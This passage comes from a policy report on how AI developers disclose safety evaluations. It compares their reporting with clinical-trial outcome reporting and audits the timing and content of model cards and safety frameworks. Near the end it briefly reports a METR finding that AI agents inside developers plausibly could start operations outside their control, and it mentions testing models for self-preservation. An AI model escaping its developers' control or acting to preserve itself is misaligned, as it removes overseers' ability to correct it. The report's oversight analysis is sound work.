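| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5, all online |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2, online only |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 76% | 58 | 23 |

A journal's willingness to publish criticism was a poor guide to its accuracy. The *New England Journal* reported main outcomes most accurately and rejected every letter, while the *BMJ* did worst on main outcomes and published both letters it received. However, the *BMJ*'s 25% is based on only four outcomes, and the journal had the best record on secondary outcomes.

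### How the editors replied

The editors of the *New England Journal* denied having made the promise. They wrote that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT", even though the journal was listed as an endorser. They also argued that they had no space to report every outcome, but their articles included an average of 2.9 undeclared new outcomes per trial.

The editors added that interested readers could compare an article with the register and protocol. But checking one article can take up to seven hours, and few doctors have that time. The editors also gave journalists a list of six supposed errors in COMPare's assessment of one trial. Goldacre and colleagues rejected all six. They say that in one case the editors confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended.

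*JAMA* replied that inaccuracies in registration documents were mainly a matter for the people who oversee the registers. It also complained that the letters were repetitive and did not name specific outcomes. The team's later letters gave full details, but the journal did not publish those either.

The *Annals* editors made a better argument, that a plan made in advance can turn out to be wrong and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". Researchers may have good reasons to change an outcome, but CONSORT allows this if they declare the change, and COMPare counted declared changes as correct reporting. The editors also said they trusted protocols more than registers, but none of the journal's five trials had a public protocol from before the start date.

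One of those articles said its protocol was available on request. When the team asked for it, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential, and *Annals* corrected the statement. In April 2016 the journal began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication. It told journalists it had already planned the change.

*The Lancet* published most of the letters, but took an average of 150 days to do so. It gives readers only two weeks to submit them. Its editors never said whether they thought the outcomes were correctly reported. The *BMJ* issued a formal correction for one of its two misreported trials.

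COMPare has some weaknesses. It covered only a handful of trials at two of the journals, and two of the senior researchers had worked with the *BMJ* on a transparency campaign. Editors may have treated letters from an organised project differently from ordinary ones. But the team published its assessment of every outcome, and critics had found only two mistakes among 756 discrepancies. The team did not judge whether the discrepancies changed any trial's conclusions, and accepts that many probably did not. An earlier review of similar studies found that switching outcomes favoured statistically significant results in about half of the trials examined.

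### What AI evaluations lack

No public register lists AI evaluations before developers run them. Outsiders can count the days between a model's release and its report, but if a company ran ten tests for dangerous capabilities and reported seven, they would have no list showing the other three. They also could not repeat COMPare's check, because developers do not publicly record in advance which results they will treat as important.

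A register of AI evaluations would need a different design from a trial register. A trial usually has one plan and one completion date, whereas developers may repeat an evaluation many times during training and revise it as models improve. Registering every run would make the important ones hard to find. A developer could instead register the tests it plans to use in deciding whether to release a model, and declare any later changes, as trial reports should under the CONSORT guidelines. If details of a test could help someone cause harm, the developer could name the risk in the register and leave out the method.

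Other lessons from drug trials apply to AI even without a register. Researchers could not reliably measure compliance with the American law until a rule specified which trials it covered, and AI developers still argue about which models count as frontier models. Companies and other sponsors submitted many more trial results as the due date approached, so a deadline seems to help even without fines. The AI commitments set no such date for evaluation results. Inexperience would be a weak excuse for the largest developers, which have plenty of staff and release models often. Laws on AI disclosure could also go largely unenforced, as the American law on trials did.

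Outsiders can check results more easily for AI models than for drugs. Repeating a drug trial means recruiting patients again, but anyone with access to a released model can run many tests on it and compare the results with the developer's report. Outsiders usually cannot test the model as it was before the developer added safeguards, so they depend on the developer for those results.

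## When AI developers publish evaluation reports, measured from release

AI developers publicize their releases, so outsiders can usually date a model's first public use to the day. Evaluation reports are almost as easy to date, but companies revise them after posting, and an observer may need archived copies to tell which version came first. Outsiders have followed the case of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro especially closely.

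### Gemini 2.5 Pro by date

Google released "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental" on 25 March 2025 and claimed that it beat rival systems on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". The dates below come from PauseAI's timeline and reporting by TIME, Nolan and Kahn and Nolan.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Google opens the model to the public and publishes nothing about safety tests | 0 |
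| 2 April | Google tells Fortune that a report is "forthcoming" | 8 |
| 3 April | A Google product head calls the release "experimental" | 9 |
| 16 April | Google releases a "preview" version and the first model card | 22 |
| 28 April | Google adds a 17-page document on specific evaluations | 34 |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer technical report | About 90 |
| 29 August | PauseAI publishes the letter from 60 British lawmakers | 157 |

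According to TIME, product head Tulsee Doshi explained that Google first releases an "experimental" model in a limited way, collects users' reactions and improves it, then publishes a model card when it launches the finished product. She added that the company had already run its safety tests. But Google had by then offered the model to hundreds of millions of free users, so the release does not seem to have been limited.

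The first model card contained little about safety. TIME counted eight pages, with only a brief section on safety tests. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, counted six. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" and said the delay might mean that Google had not finished its tests, or that it had a new policy of withholding results until it releases a model to all its users.

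Google's own account contradicts the first explanation. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had done its evaluations before the release. If so, Google had the results by 25 March and took 22 days to publish a summary and 34 days to publish the details. Waiting for other parties' consent is not a convincing explanation either, since the first card did not mention any outside testers. Internal checking may account for some of the delay, but three weeks is a long time to check six or eight pages.

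According to the document of 28 April, the model showed "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The document also mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. Google named some in August, telling TIME it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and with Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said the institute had received the model only after the release on 25 March.

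### The accusations and the wording

In April Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate", and in August it said it was fulfilling them. Its critics made several accusations, some of which fit the wording of the commitments much better than others.

The most familiar accusation is that the model card came too late. The Seoul promise to "publicly report" a model's capabilities and limitations sets no deadline, so a company that publishes 22 days after release has still reported. Critics have a stronger argument when they appeal to the promise's purpose, because people deciding whether to rely on a model need to know its limitations when they start using it.

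PauseAI also accuses Google of violating the spirit of clause I, because the first card appeared almost a month after the release and did not mention external testing. But clause I is about assessing risks and does not require a company to publish anything. The British institute's late access is more relevant to the clause, because a test that begins after a release cannot inform the decision to release.

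Even so, the wording gives Google two defences. Companies need only consider the results of outside tests "as appropriate". The clause also refers to independent evaluators, a company's home government, and other bodies that its government considers appropriate. AGORA's copy of the text defines the home government as that of the country where the company is headquartered, which for Google is the United States. Google therefore did not owe the British institute access under clause I unless the American government had asked for it. Nolan and Kahn report that Google had given the institute earlier generations of Gemini, so critics could reasonably ask why it waited this time. Google did not tell Nolan and Kahn whether the American government's own institute had tested the model.

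The accusation under clause VIII is stronger. Google had promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments help to assess its models. Journalists asked it about this in April, and it did not answer. It named the testers only in August, 157 days after the release, in a statement to a magazine. It did not say what they had tested, and it said only that the institute's access came after the release, not when. Google therefore went five months without doing what it had promised, but clause VIII sets no deadline, so it is unclear whether this was a breach or only a slow response.

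The lawmakers based their letter on the Seoul text, but the White House commitments might have given them a stronger case. In those commitments, Google had promised to publish a report on each significant public release within scope, including the results of adversarial testing. Nolan and Kahn consider Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly in scope. According to Bankston, the card of 16 April lacked those results, so Google did not publish the promised report until 28 April at the earliest. Google has a weaker defense in calling the model "experimental" here, because the promise applies to public releases, and a model that anyone can use free of charge has been publicly released.

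Google could also reply that it published more than some of its competitors. Nolan describes Meta's Llama 4 model card as about as brief as Google's first card, and Google had added two longer documents by the time the letter appeared. TIME reported that xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4. This is a good reason not to treat Google as the worst offender, but it is not a defense against the accusation under clause VIII, because that promise was about Google's own conduct.

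### Prompt, late and missing reports in 2025

Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of many releases that year, and Anthropic and OpenAI published some of their evaluation reports on the day of release. The table measures time from the first use by anyone outside the company.

| Model and developer | First outside access, 2025 | First evaluation report | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research, OpenAI | February | February | 22 |
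| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic | 24 February | Same day | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google | 25 March | 16 April | 22 |
| Llama 4, Meta | 5 April | By 9 April | 4 at most |
| GPT-4.1, OpenAI | April | None planned | No report |
| o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI | 16 April | Same day | 0 |
| Grok 4, xAI | 9 July | 20 August at the earliest | At least 42 |
| GPT-5, OpenAI | August | Same day | 0 |

Journalists wrote about several of these releases because a report was late, thin or missing, so an average of the lags would make the industry look less punctual than it was. The table stops in 2025, so it cannot show whether developers have become more punctual since. It does show that companies can publish a report on the day of release, even for their most important models.

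OpenAI's record is the most uneven. It published evaluation reports for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 on the day of release, but took 22 days for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. The company told TIME that it had done "rigorous safety testing" before the launch, so the tests were apparently finished and only the report was late, as with Gemini.

OpenAI's findings in those tests make the delay more serious. METR quotes OpenAI's finding that, before the company added safeguards, models like deep research were close to being able to "meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". The public could therefore use the tool for three weeks before reading about one of its most worrying test results. The late document on Gemini 2.5 Pro also contained unwelcome news about hacking. Both cases fit the theory that bad news comes out late, but two cases are too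 few to support it. A proper test would also need to check whether the same-day reports contained milder findings.

OpenAI may not have owed a report on GPT-4.1. It argued that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and this is sound under the Seoul text, which defines frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". OpenAI already had better models. But Kahn and Nolan point out that the company promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an earlier model. OpenAI's tests had shown that GPT-4o could pose certain risks, though below the level at which the company would have refused to release it. Without a report, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-4.1 crossed that level.

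It is unclear when xAI published the model card for Grok 4. The card is dated 20 August, but TIME reported on 29 August that xAI had not yet released a safety report. Either TIME missed the card or xAI posted it later than its date. The lag was at least 42 days in both cases, almost twice as long as for Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments but was not among the companies that accepted the White House commitments in July 2023, so it had made fewer promises than Google about reporting on each release.

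### Which release starts the clock

Everyone in the Gemini dispute roughly agreed on when Google published its documents, but not on when it should have. The measured delay depends heavily on which event it is counted from.

| Trigger for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Lag to the first model card | Lag to the 17-page document |
|---|---|---|
| First internal use, date not public | More than 22 days | More than 34 days |
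| Experimental release, 25 March | 22 days | 34 days |
| Rollout to all free users, by 3 April | 13 to 22 days | 25 to 34 days |
| Preview release, 16 April | 0 days | 12 days |
| Final version, June | About two months early | About seven weeks early |

The third row gives a range because sources differ on when free access opened to everyone. PauseAI says 25 March, whereas TIME says a few days before 3 April.

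Under the rule Doshi described, Google was not late. It had said it would publish a model card when it launched the finished product, and it published one while the model was still a preview. PauseAI considers the preview essentially the same model as the experimental version. If so, only the label changed on 16 April, and Google chose the label.

If the deadline for a report depends on how a company labels its model, the company can publish late without appearing to. Suppose two companies release equally capable models to the public on 1 March and publish their reports on 1 May. The first calls its model finished at release, so its lag is 61 days. The second calls its model a preview until 1 May, so its lag is zero, even though the public waited just as long for its report. Google's critics therefore asked it to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model.

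That definition still leaves out limited releases, in which a company gives a model to selected customers before anyone else. A limited release is a sensible precaution if the model might be dangerous, because the company can watch how a few users behave. But those customers may act on the model's output in ways that affect people who never agreed to take part. If the delay is measured only from general release, a company could run a limited release for months before publishing its report and still count as on time. Measuring from the day the first outside customer receives the model would close this gap. Outside testers should not count as customers, since otherwise a company that had its model independently tested would be measured from the day the testers received it.

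Internal use is the earliest possible trigger and the hardest to apply. A developer's own staff may use a model for weeks before its release, and some dangers, such as theft of the model, exist from then on. The duty to assess risks in clause I of the Seoul text covers this period, but developers seldom announce when internal use begins, so outsiders usually cannot calculate the lag. This trigger would also make developers that test for longer look slower to publish. If two companies each published a report on the day of release, one that had tested its model internally for 60 days would have a lag of 60 days, while one that had tested for five days would have a lag of five.

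An observer could get around this by reporting more than one lag, counting from first outside access and from general release, and giving the internal date when the company discloses it. A large difference between the first two lags would show that many people were using the model before the developer considered it finished.

Whether a developer keeps its promise depends on what each report must cover as well as when it is due. Google told Kahn and Nolan that it would publish its more complete safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that Google might therefore stop reporting separately on versions adapted for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model. If the promise applies to families, a single report may fulfil it for every version in a family, including those Google has not yet built.

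Google's release pace in 2026 has made this a bigger issue. Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, reported in September that Google was releasing its Flash models, the smallest versions of Gemini, at a record pace while its flagship had yet to appear. That is roughly one a month, so if Google took 34 days to publish detailed results for each, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, users might have moved on to the next model before they could read about the last one. Under the White House wording that Google accepted in July 2023, it would owe a report on a Flash model only if it was more powerful than the industry frontier at the time.

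### The promise with a deadline

At Seoul, companies promised safety frameworks by the next summit, in France, so there is no argument about what triggers the deadline. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives the date as 10 February 2025.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names twelve companies with published frameworks, six with none, and two with related documents. The total of twenty matches the number of signatories, so all twelve publishers must have signed. The publication rate is therefore exactly 60%.

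| Signatories | Number | Framework published | Related document only | Nothing published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sixteen | 16 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Joined later | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

The four original signatories that had not published were Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese company Zhipu. Two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later and had not published either. The same deadline may be unfair to the later signatories, since the UK government added them to its official list only on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit.

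The two related documents are harder to classify. IBM summarised how it already governed its AI systems, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither. The wording supports excluding IBM's summary, because companies promised a framework "focused on severe risks" and the summary did not provide one. Counting both documents would raise the publication rate to 70%.

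Most of the companies that published apparently did so on time, some only just. The web address of Amazon's framework ends in "2-7-final-2-9", which suggests that staff finished it on 9 February, the day before the deadline. The copy of xAI's framework that METR linked to in March was marked as a draft and has the date 20 February in its file name, ten days after the deadline. But that date may be from a revision, so xAI could have published an earlier version on time.

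Nvidia was probably late. An earlier copy of METR's list, made after xAI's draft had appeared, still has Nvidia among the companies without a framework. METR's March 2025 report includes Nvidia, so it was at most seven weeks late. If xAI and Nvidia both missed the deadline, ten of the twenty signatories met it, including nine of the original sixteen.

The remaining companies missed the deadline by far more. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (November 2025) still counted eight signatories without a framework, including all three Chinese ones. The December edition of METR's report and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) give the same total of twelve publishers. These counts may not be independent, since researchers in this field often rely on METR's list. If they are right, eight companies were at least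 294 days late at the start of December, and no company had published a first framework since March.

The approaching deadline does seem to have prompted some companies to publish. METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered three companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Seven months later there were twelve frameworks to compare, and several of the new ones were dated within days of the summit. Drug trial sponsors behaved similarly when their results were nearly due. After the summit, though, the companies that had missed the deadline had little reason to hurry.

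The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit watchdog, judged the same sixteen companies more strictly. Nine days after the deadline, it said that ten had left at least part of the promise unfulfilled, which means six had fulfilled all of it. It gave an F to six companies, the same number that METR counted as having published no framework. The other four that fell short included Meta and xAI, which had both published a document by March. So 62.5% of the original signatories kept the promise if publication is enough, and 37.5% did if the document must also contain everything promised.

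Frameworks also do little to fix the lack of a deadline for evaluation reports. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks cover how often, or at what stage, the developer will test its models, but a testing schedule does not set a date for publishing the results.

### Whether the champions were more punctual

The seven companies that accepted the White House commitments in July 2023 can fairly be treated as champions here, because they acted ten months before Seoul. All of them except Inflection published a safety framework (six of seven, or 86%). Of the other thirteen Seoul signatories, six (46%) published one. Excluding the four that joined later barely changes the gap, since four of the remaining nine (44%) published one.

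Part of this lead may have existed before the promise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks by August 2024 and might well have written them without the promise. Excluding those three companies, three of the four remaining champions published, compared with six of the other thirteen companies. The champions still lead, but the comparison depends on very few companies. The champions also include several of the richest companies in the industry, which can easily pay people to write such a document.

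The champions differ too much in when they publish evaluation reports to be treated as one group. In 2025 Anthropic published on the day it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta within four days of releasing Llama 4, and Google 22 days after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's record alone ranges from publishing on the day of release to never publishing. Most of these lags are shorter than xAI's for Grok 4, but xAI is only one company, and a single release is weak evidence of a developer's habits.

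Anthropic has perhaps the best claim to be both outspoken and punctual. It published the first safety framework, in September 2023, and received the highest grade the Midas Project gave any company, a B-minus. But it released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024 with a more general model card, and the detailed report METR cites on how Anthropic tested the model under that framework is dated 19 May, 76 days later. Google took 34 days to publish detailed results for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

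## What AI developers' disclosures contain, scored by outside researchers

A developer can publish an evaluation report on the day it releases a model and still leave out much of what readers need to judge the model. Researchers have measured these gaps with scoring audits. They turn a promise into yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and search public documents for the answers. A company's score is usually the share of indicators it meets.

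### Turning eight promises into thirty questions

Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had accepted the White House commitments by the summer of 2024, including Apple, which joined that July. The eight commitments go well beyond publication and include testing models before release, marking AI-generated content and protecting model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

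The researchers divided each commitment into two to seven indicators, using the commitment's own words. For each company, they collected documents such as policies, technical reports and model cards. They then used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed, and read the results themselves. They counted only what companies had published by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports, so each company's score depended largely on what it chose to publish.

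OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), and Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%. The average score is 53.3% in the published paper's results section, 54% in its abstract, and 52% in the abstract on the journal's website. The best figure is 53.3%, because it matches the table of individual scores in the longer version by Wang and colleagues, which contains 256 passes out of 480.

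The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The published results also list this average as 22.9%, which cannot be right. No company scored above two-thirds, so even if the other five had all scored that high, the average would have been about 21%.

Seven indicators cover public reporting, the one commitment that requires companies to publish evaluation results.

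| What a company had to report | Companies that did so, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | 16 |
| Inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Limitations | 12 |
| Appropriate uses | 12 |
| Risks to society | 7 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 |

Every company described what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Companies met the first four indicators in the table 86% of the time, but the last three just 35%. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published safety evaluations, but of these only Anthropic and OpenAI also got credit for adversarial testing. Even OpenAI failed the indicators on limitations and appropriate uses.

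### Whether silence should count as failure

On the indicator for safety evaluations, the researchers gave the software company Adobe a zero and wrote "No relevant evidence found." Adobe would have scored zero whether it had run no evaluations, kept the results private, or published them somewhere the researchers did not look.

Vague disclosures can also fail to earn credit. Adobe said its staff tested Firefly, its image generator, by trying to make it misbehave, but the researchers gave Adobe no credit for internal testing because it was unclear which risks the tests covered.

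The case for counting silence as failure is that companies could otherwise raise their scores by publishing less. Suppose a company has shown that it meets 15 of 30 indicators, has failed five, and has published nothing on the other ten. It scores 50% if those ten count as failures. If the researchers left them out, it would score 75% and have no reason to publish anything on them.

Only the commitment on public reporting requires a company to publish anything. A company can therefore keep its promise to protect its weights and still score zero because it keeps the details secret. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a company may not be free to disclose what it has shared with a government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with governments, but others may have done so privately.

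The rule is therefore fair for public reporting, where a company that stays silent has broken its promise. Even there, the researchers scored each company on its leading model, which may not always have been powerful enough to be covered by the July 2023 wording. For the other commitments, a low score mainly shows that outsiders cannot check whether the company kept its promise.

The audit gave fourteen companies full scores on the commitment to mark AI-generated content, many of them because they made no models that produce sound or images. Without the four indicators for that commitment, the average score across all companies drops from 53% to about 47%.

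Weak and strong efforts also get the same mark on yes-or-no indicators. In 2024 the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. Several had promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, then excluded important safety problems from their schemes. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, complained that even where companies claimed to have tested thoroughly, "we don't actually know the results of their red teaming".

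### Transparency scores fell, but the questions changed

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how companies build their models, what they disclose about them, and how people use them. The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025.

Changes in method explain part of both the rise and the fall. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports for the index, and companies responded by publishing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators, in several cases to "raise the bar," according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). They also scored four companies for the first time, and gathered the evidence themselves for six that had not submitted a report.

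The new companies cannot account for the whole fall, because several existing companies' scores also fell. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Tougher indicators could explain the small losses. Mistral did not submit a report in 2025, which may have lowered its score, but Meta did submit one and its score still halved.

The clearest evidence that companies have actually become less open is that they have stopped publishing information they used to publish. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model. It disclosed neither in 2025, although its overall score was still among the highest.

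The index gives credit for evaluation results only if the company published them when it released the model. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually run many evaluations but give too little detail for anyone else to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. This matters because a model may do well on questions it saw in training without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

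OpenAI ranked first in the White House audit, but second to last among the six companies that the transparency index has scored in all three years. The index also covers training data, energy use and customers, about which OpenAI made no promise to the White House. The two audits share some researchers, so a difference in scorers probably doesn't explain the gap.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, took the top six places in the White House audit, but the five that the transparency index scored were all in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a low ranking but gain little from a high one.

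### Safety grades that reward advocacy

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses what companies do about safety as well as what they disclose. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Four of the eight companies in the previous edition, from winter 2025, received lower grades this time, and only Meta improved. The institute kept 35 indicators and added two, on safety incidents and military use, and these additions may have contributed to the lower grades. Panel members decide how much weight to give each indicator, and their individual grades are confidential, so an outsider cannot work out exactly why a grade changed.

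The grades for sharing information are higher, with a B+ for Anthropic and a B− each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But two of the ten indicators behind them are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company could therefore get a better grade by endorsing a statement, without publishing another test result. Because the grade combines advocacy with disclosure, it is a poor test of whether companies that advocate openness disclose more.

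The institute is also an advocate. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes its chair, Max Tegmark, saying AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". The institute publishes the evidence behind its grades, so readers can check the facts even if they disagree with the panel.

### A promise to share results is not a result

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 54%, so at least one competitor has already filled many of the gaps.

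These scores measure what companies say they will do. A company can therefore get credit for a promise it later breaks, or score badly despite publishing excellent reports that its framework never promised.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) quotes two developers' promises about what they will publish. OpenAI has said that its published information will include the scope of its testing, evaluations for each category of risk it tracks, and its reasons for deploying a model. Anthropic has promised to release "key information", leaving out sensitive details. OpenAI's promise is easier to check because it is more specific, but readers can only tell whether OpenAI kept it by looking at its reports.

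| Audit | What it scores | Highest | Lowest | Typical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of keeping the White House commitments | OpenAI, 83.3% | Apple, 13.3% | Mean 53.3% |
| Wan and colleagues | Disclosure about building, testing and use | IBM, 95 out of 100 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | Mean 41 |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practice and disclosure | Anthropic, C+ | Mistral, F | Mean D |
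| Stelling and colleagues | Promises in safety frameworks | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% | Median 18% |

### What readers need to judge a test

The STREAM standard covers in detail how a report describes each test, which none of these audits does. It applies only to benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a method of marking the answers. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, campaign groups and AI companies, then listed the standard's 28 criteria in six groups.

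If a report says only that a model scored 60% on a virology test, readers cannot tell whether that is alarming. They also need to know which danger the test relates to, how many questions it has and how the testers marked the answers. A score of 60% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points on a test with 33 questions, but less than 6 points on one with 300.

Readers also need to know how hard the testers tried to get good answers from the model, which researchers call elicitation. A model may do much better with several attempts, a search tool or carefully written prompts. It may appear less dangerous than it is if the developer tests it only with safeguards on, since someone may later find a way around them. Readers also need to know how human experts score on the same questions, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. A developer that names that result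 before the test, as researchers do with outcomes in drug trials, will find it harder to explain away a high score.

### Three reports compared with the standard

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed published in spring 2025, so the sample probably makes the industry look better than it was. However, the companies wrote the reports before STREAM existed.

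All three researchers had helped write the standard, which might have made them demanding judges. For most tests, two of them scored each criterion separately, and then the whole group settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to challenge the results.

The report on o3 did fairly well by comparison. For its best-documented test, it at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, though for another it met only 8 of 22. The table shows one item from each of STREAM's six groups.

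| What STREAM asks for | What the o3 report contains |
|---|---|
| An example question and answer | None |
| The type of question and any change from the usual method | The type for its virology test; a clear explanation of a change to another test |
| Full details of elicitation | Not given |
| A measure of uncertainty | None for the virology test |
| Human scores for comparison | Given for the virology test |
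| A result that would disprove the conclusion | Not specified |

The virology test shows why such details matter. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so readers could easily conclude that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio, which developed the test, later tried both models on its recommended version, which requires them to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%.

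OpenAI stated in its report that it had used the single-answer version, and SecureBio published its recommended method only later. But OpenAI did not warn readers that an easier test might hide a difference between the models. In the same report, it clearly explained a change to another test, on laboratory protocols, so it evidently knew how to make such disclosures.

Unlike the other two reports, Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave margins of error for the virology test, but it compared the model only with earlier Gemini models and not with people. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. The human scores in virology came from the harder version of the test, which makes the model look better than it should in that comparison. Even so, readers of Google's report could learn that Gemini had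 improved, but not that it was at or near expert level. The report met at most 5 of 19 criteria on any test, although Google published it three months after releasing the model.

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met up to 11 of 23 criteria. It described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example question, so readers could not tell whether the test measured the model's recall of facts or its ability to plan the steps of an attack, which would be much more worrying.

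Developers could fill many of the gaps in their reports by copying each other. A report that combined the best practices from all three would at least partly satisfy 16 of 23 criteria, but would fully satisfy only eight. None of the reports even partly met the other seven, which include giving an example question, full details of elicitation and a concrete result that would disprove the conclusion.

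Developers may have improved their reports since then, but part of the problem is the format most of them use. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the original model card design does not require developers to link each ability they test to the benchmark, prompts and scoring method.

A better format could also mislead people. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) warns of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a complete report as proof that its tests were good. A report could also meet every STREAM criterion while describing a poor test, but readers would have the information to see that the test was poor.

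### The terms for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can look at material that a developer does not publish, but the developer usually decides how much they see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that evaluators often get limited access, little information and not much time. They propose three levels for describing an evaluator's access:

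- At the first level, evaluators can send prompts and read the replies, and they get minimal information about the model.
- The second gives them partial access to the model's workings and substantial information.
- The third gives them full access to its workings and comprehensive information.

If a report stated the level of access an evaluator had, readers would know how much weight to give to the evaluator's failure to find a problem. An evaluator who has only a week and can use the model only through a chat window may miss something that one with full access would find.

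Some developers already disclose useful details about external safety testing. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute an early version of a model on 22 September 2025 to test for threats such as self-preservation. Anthropic also named Apollo Research as an evaluator, and disclosed more about its evaluators than Google did about those of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

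Outside evaluators gave Anthropic summaries of their first findings so it could try to reproduce them. This helps catch mistakes, but it also lets a developer see criticism early and perhaps argue for softer wording. The IMF counts the deletions governments obtain from its reports, and an evaluator could also publish the number of passages a developer asked it to change or remove.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for giving METR more access to non-public information and more editorial independence than it had in earlier projects.

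METR still depends on companies' goodwill. METR's *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided it with access and tokens, the units in which companies measure use of a model. This gives METR a reason to avoid offending developers, but it did publish the unwelcome finding that AI agents inside the four companies plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small operations outside their developers' control.

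METR also publishes reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, including two in March and May 2026. A separate review lets readers see where the evaluator disagrees with the company, which a developer can leave out of its own summary. The evaluator still has to keep some information confidential, and in February 2026 METR described its approach to protecting it.

AVERI works on audits of frontier AI. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), it argues that a credible audit needs deep and secure access to non-public information, and it has run a pilot to show how a company could provide that access. Its leader, Miles Brundage, previously led policy research at OpenAI.

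### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

There is little evidence yet of what the pledges have changed. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and a second round of risk assessments from August to October, but neither is good evidence that the pledges have given evaluators more access. The second round began before the pledges, and METR had said in May that it tentatively planned one for late 2026. The Opus 5.5 evaluation came after Amodei's commitment, but METR had done similar work with developers before, including on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

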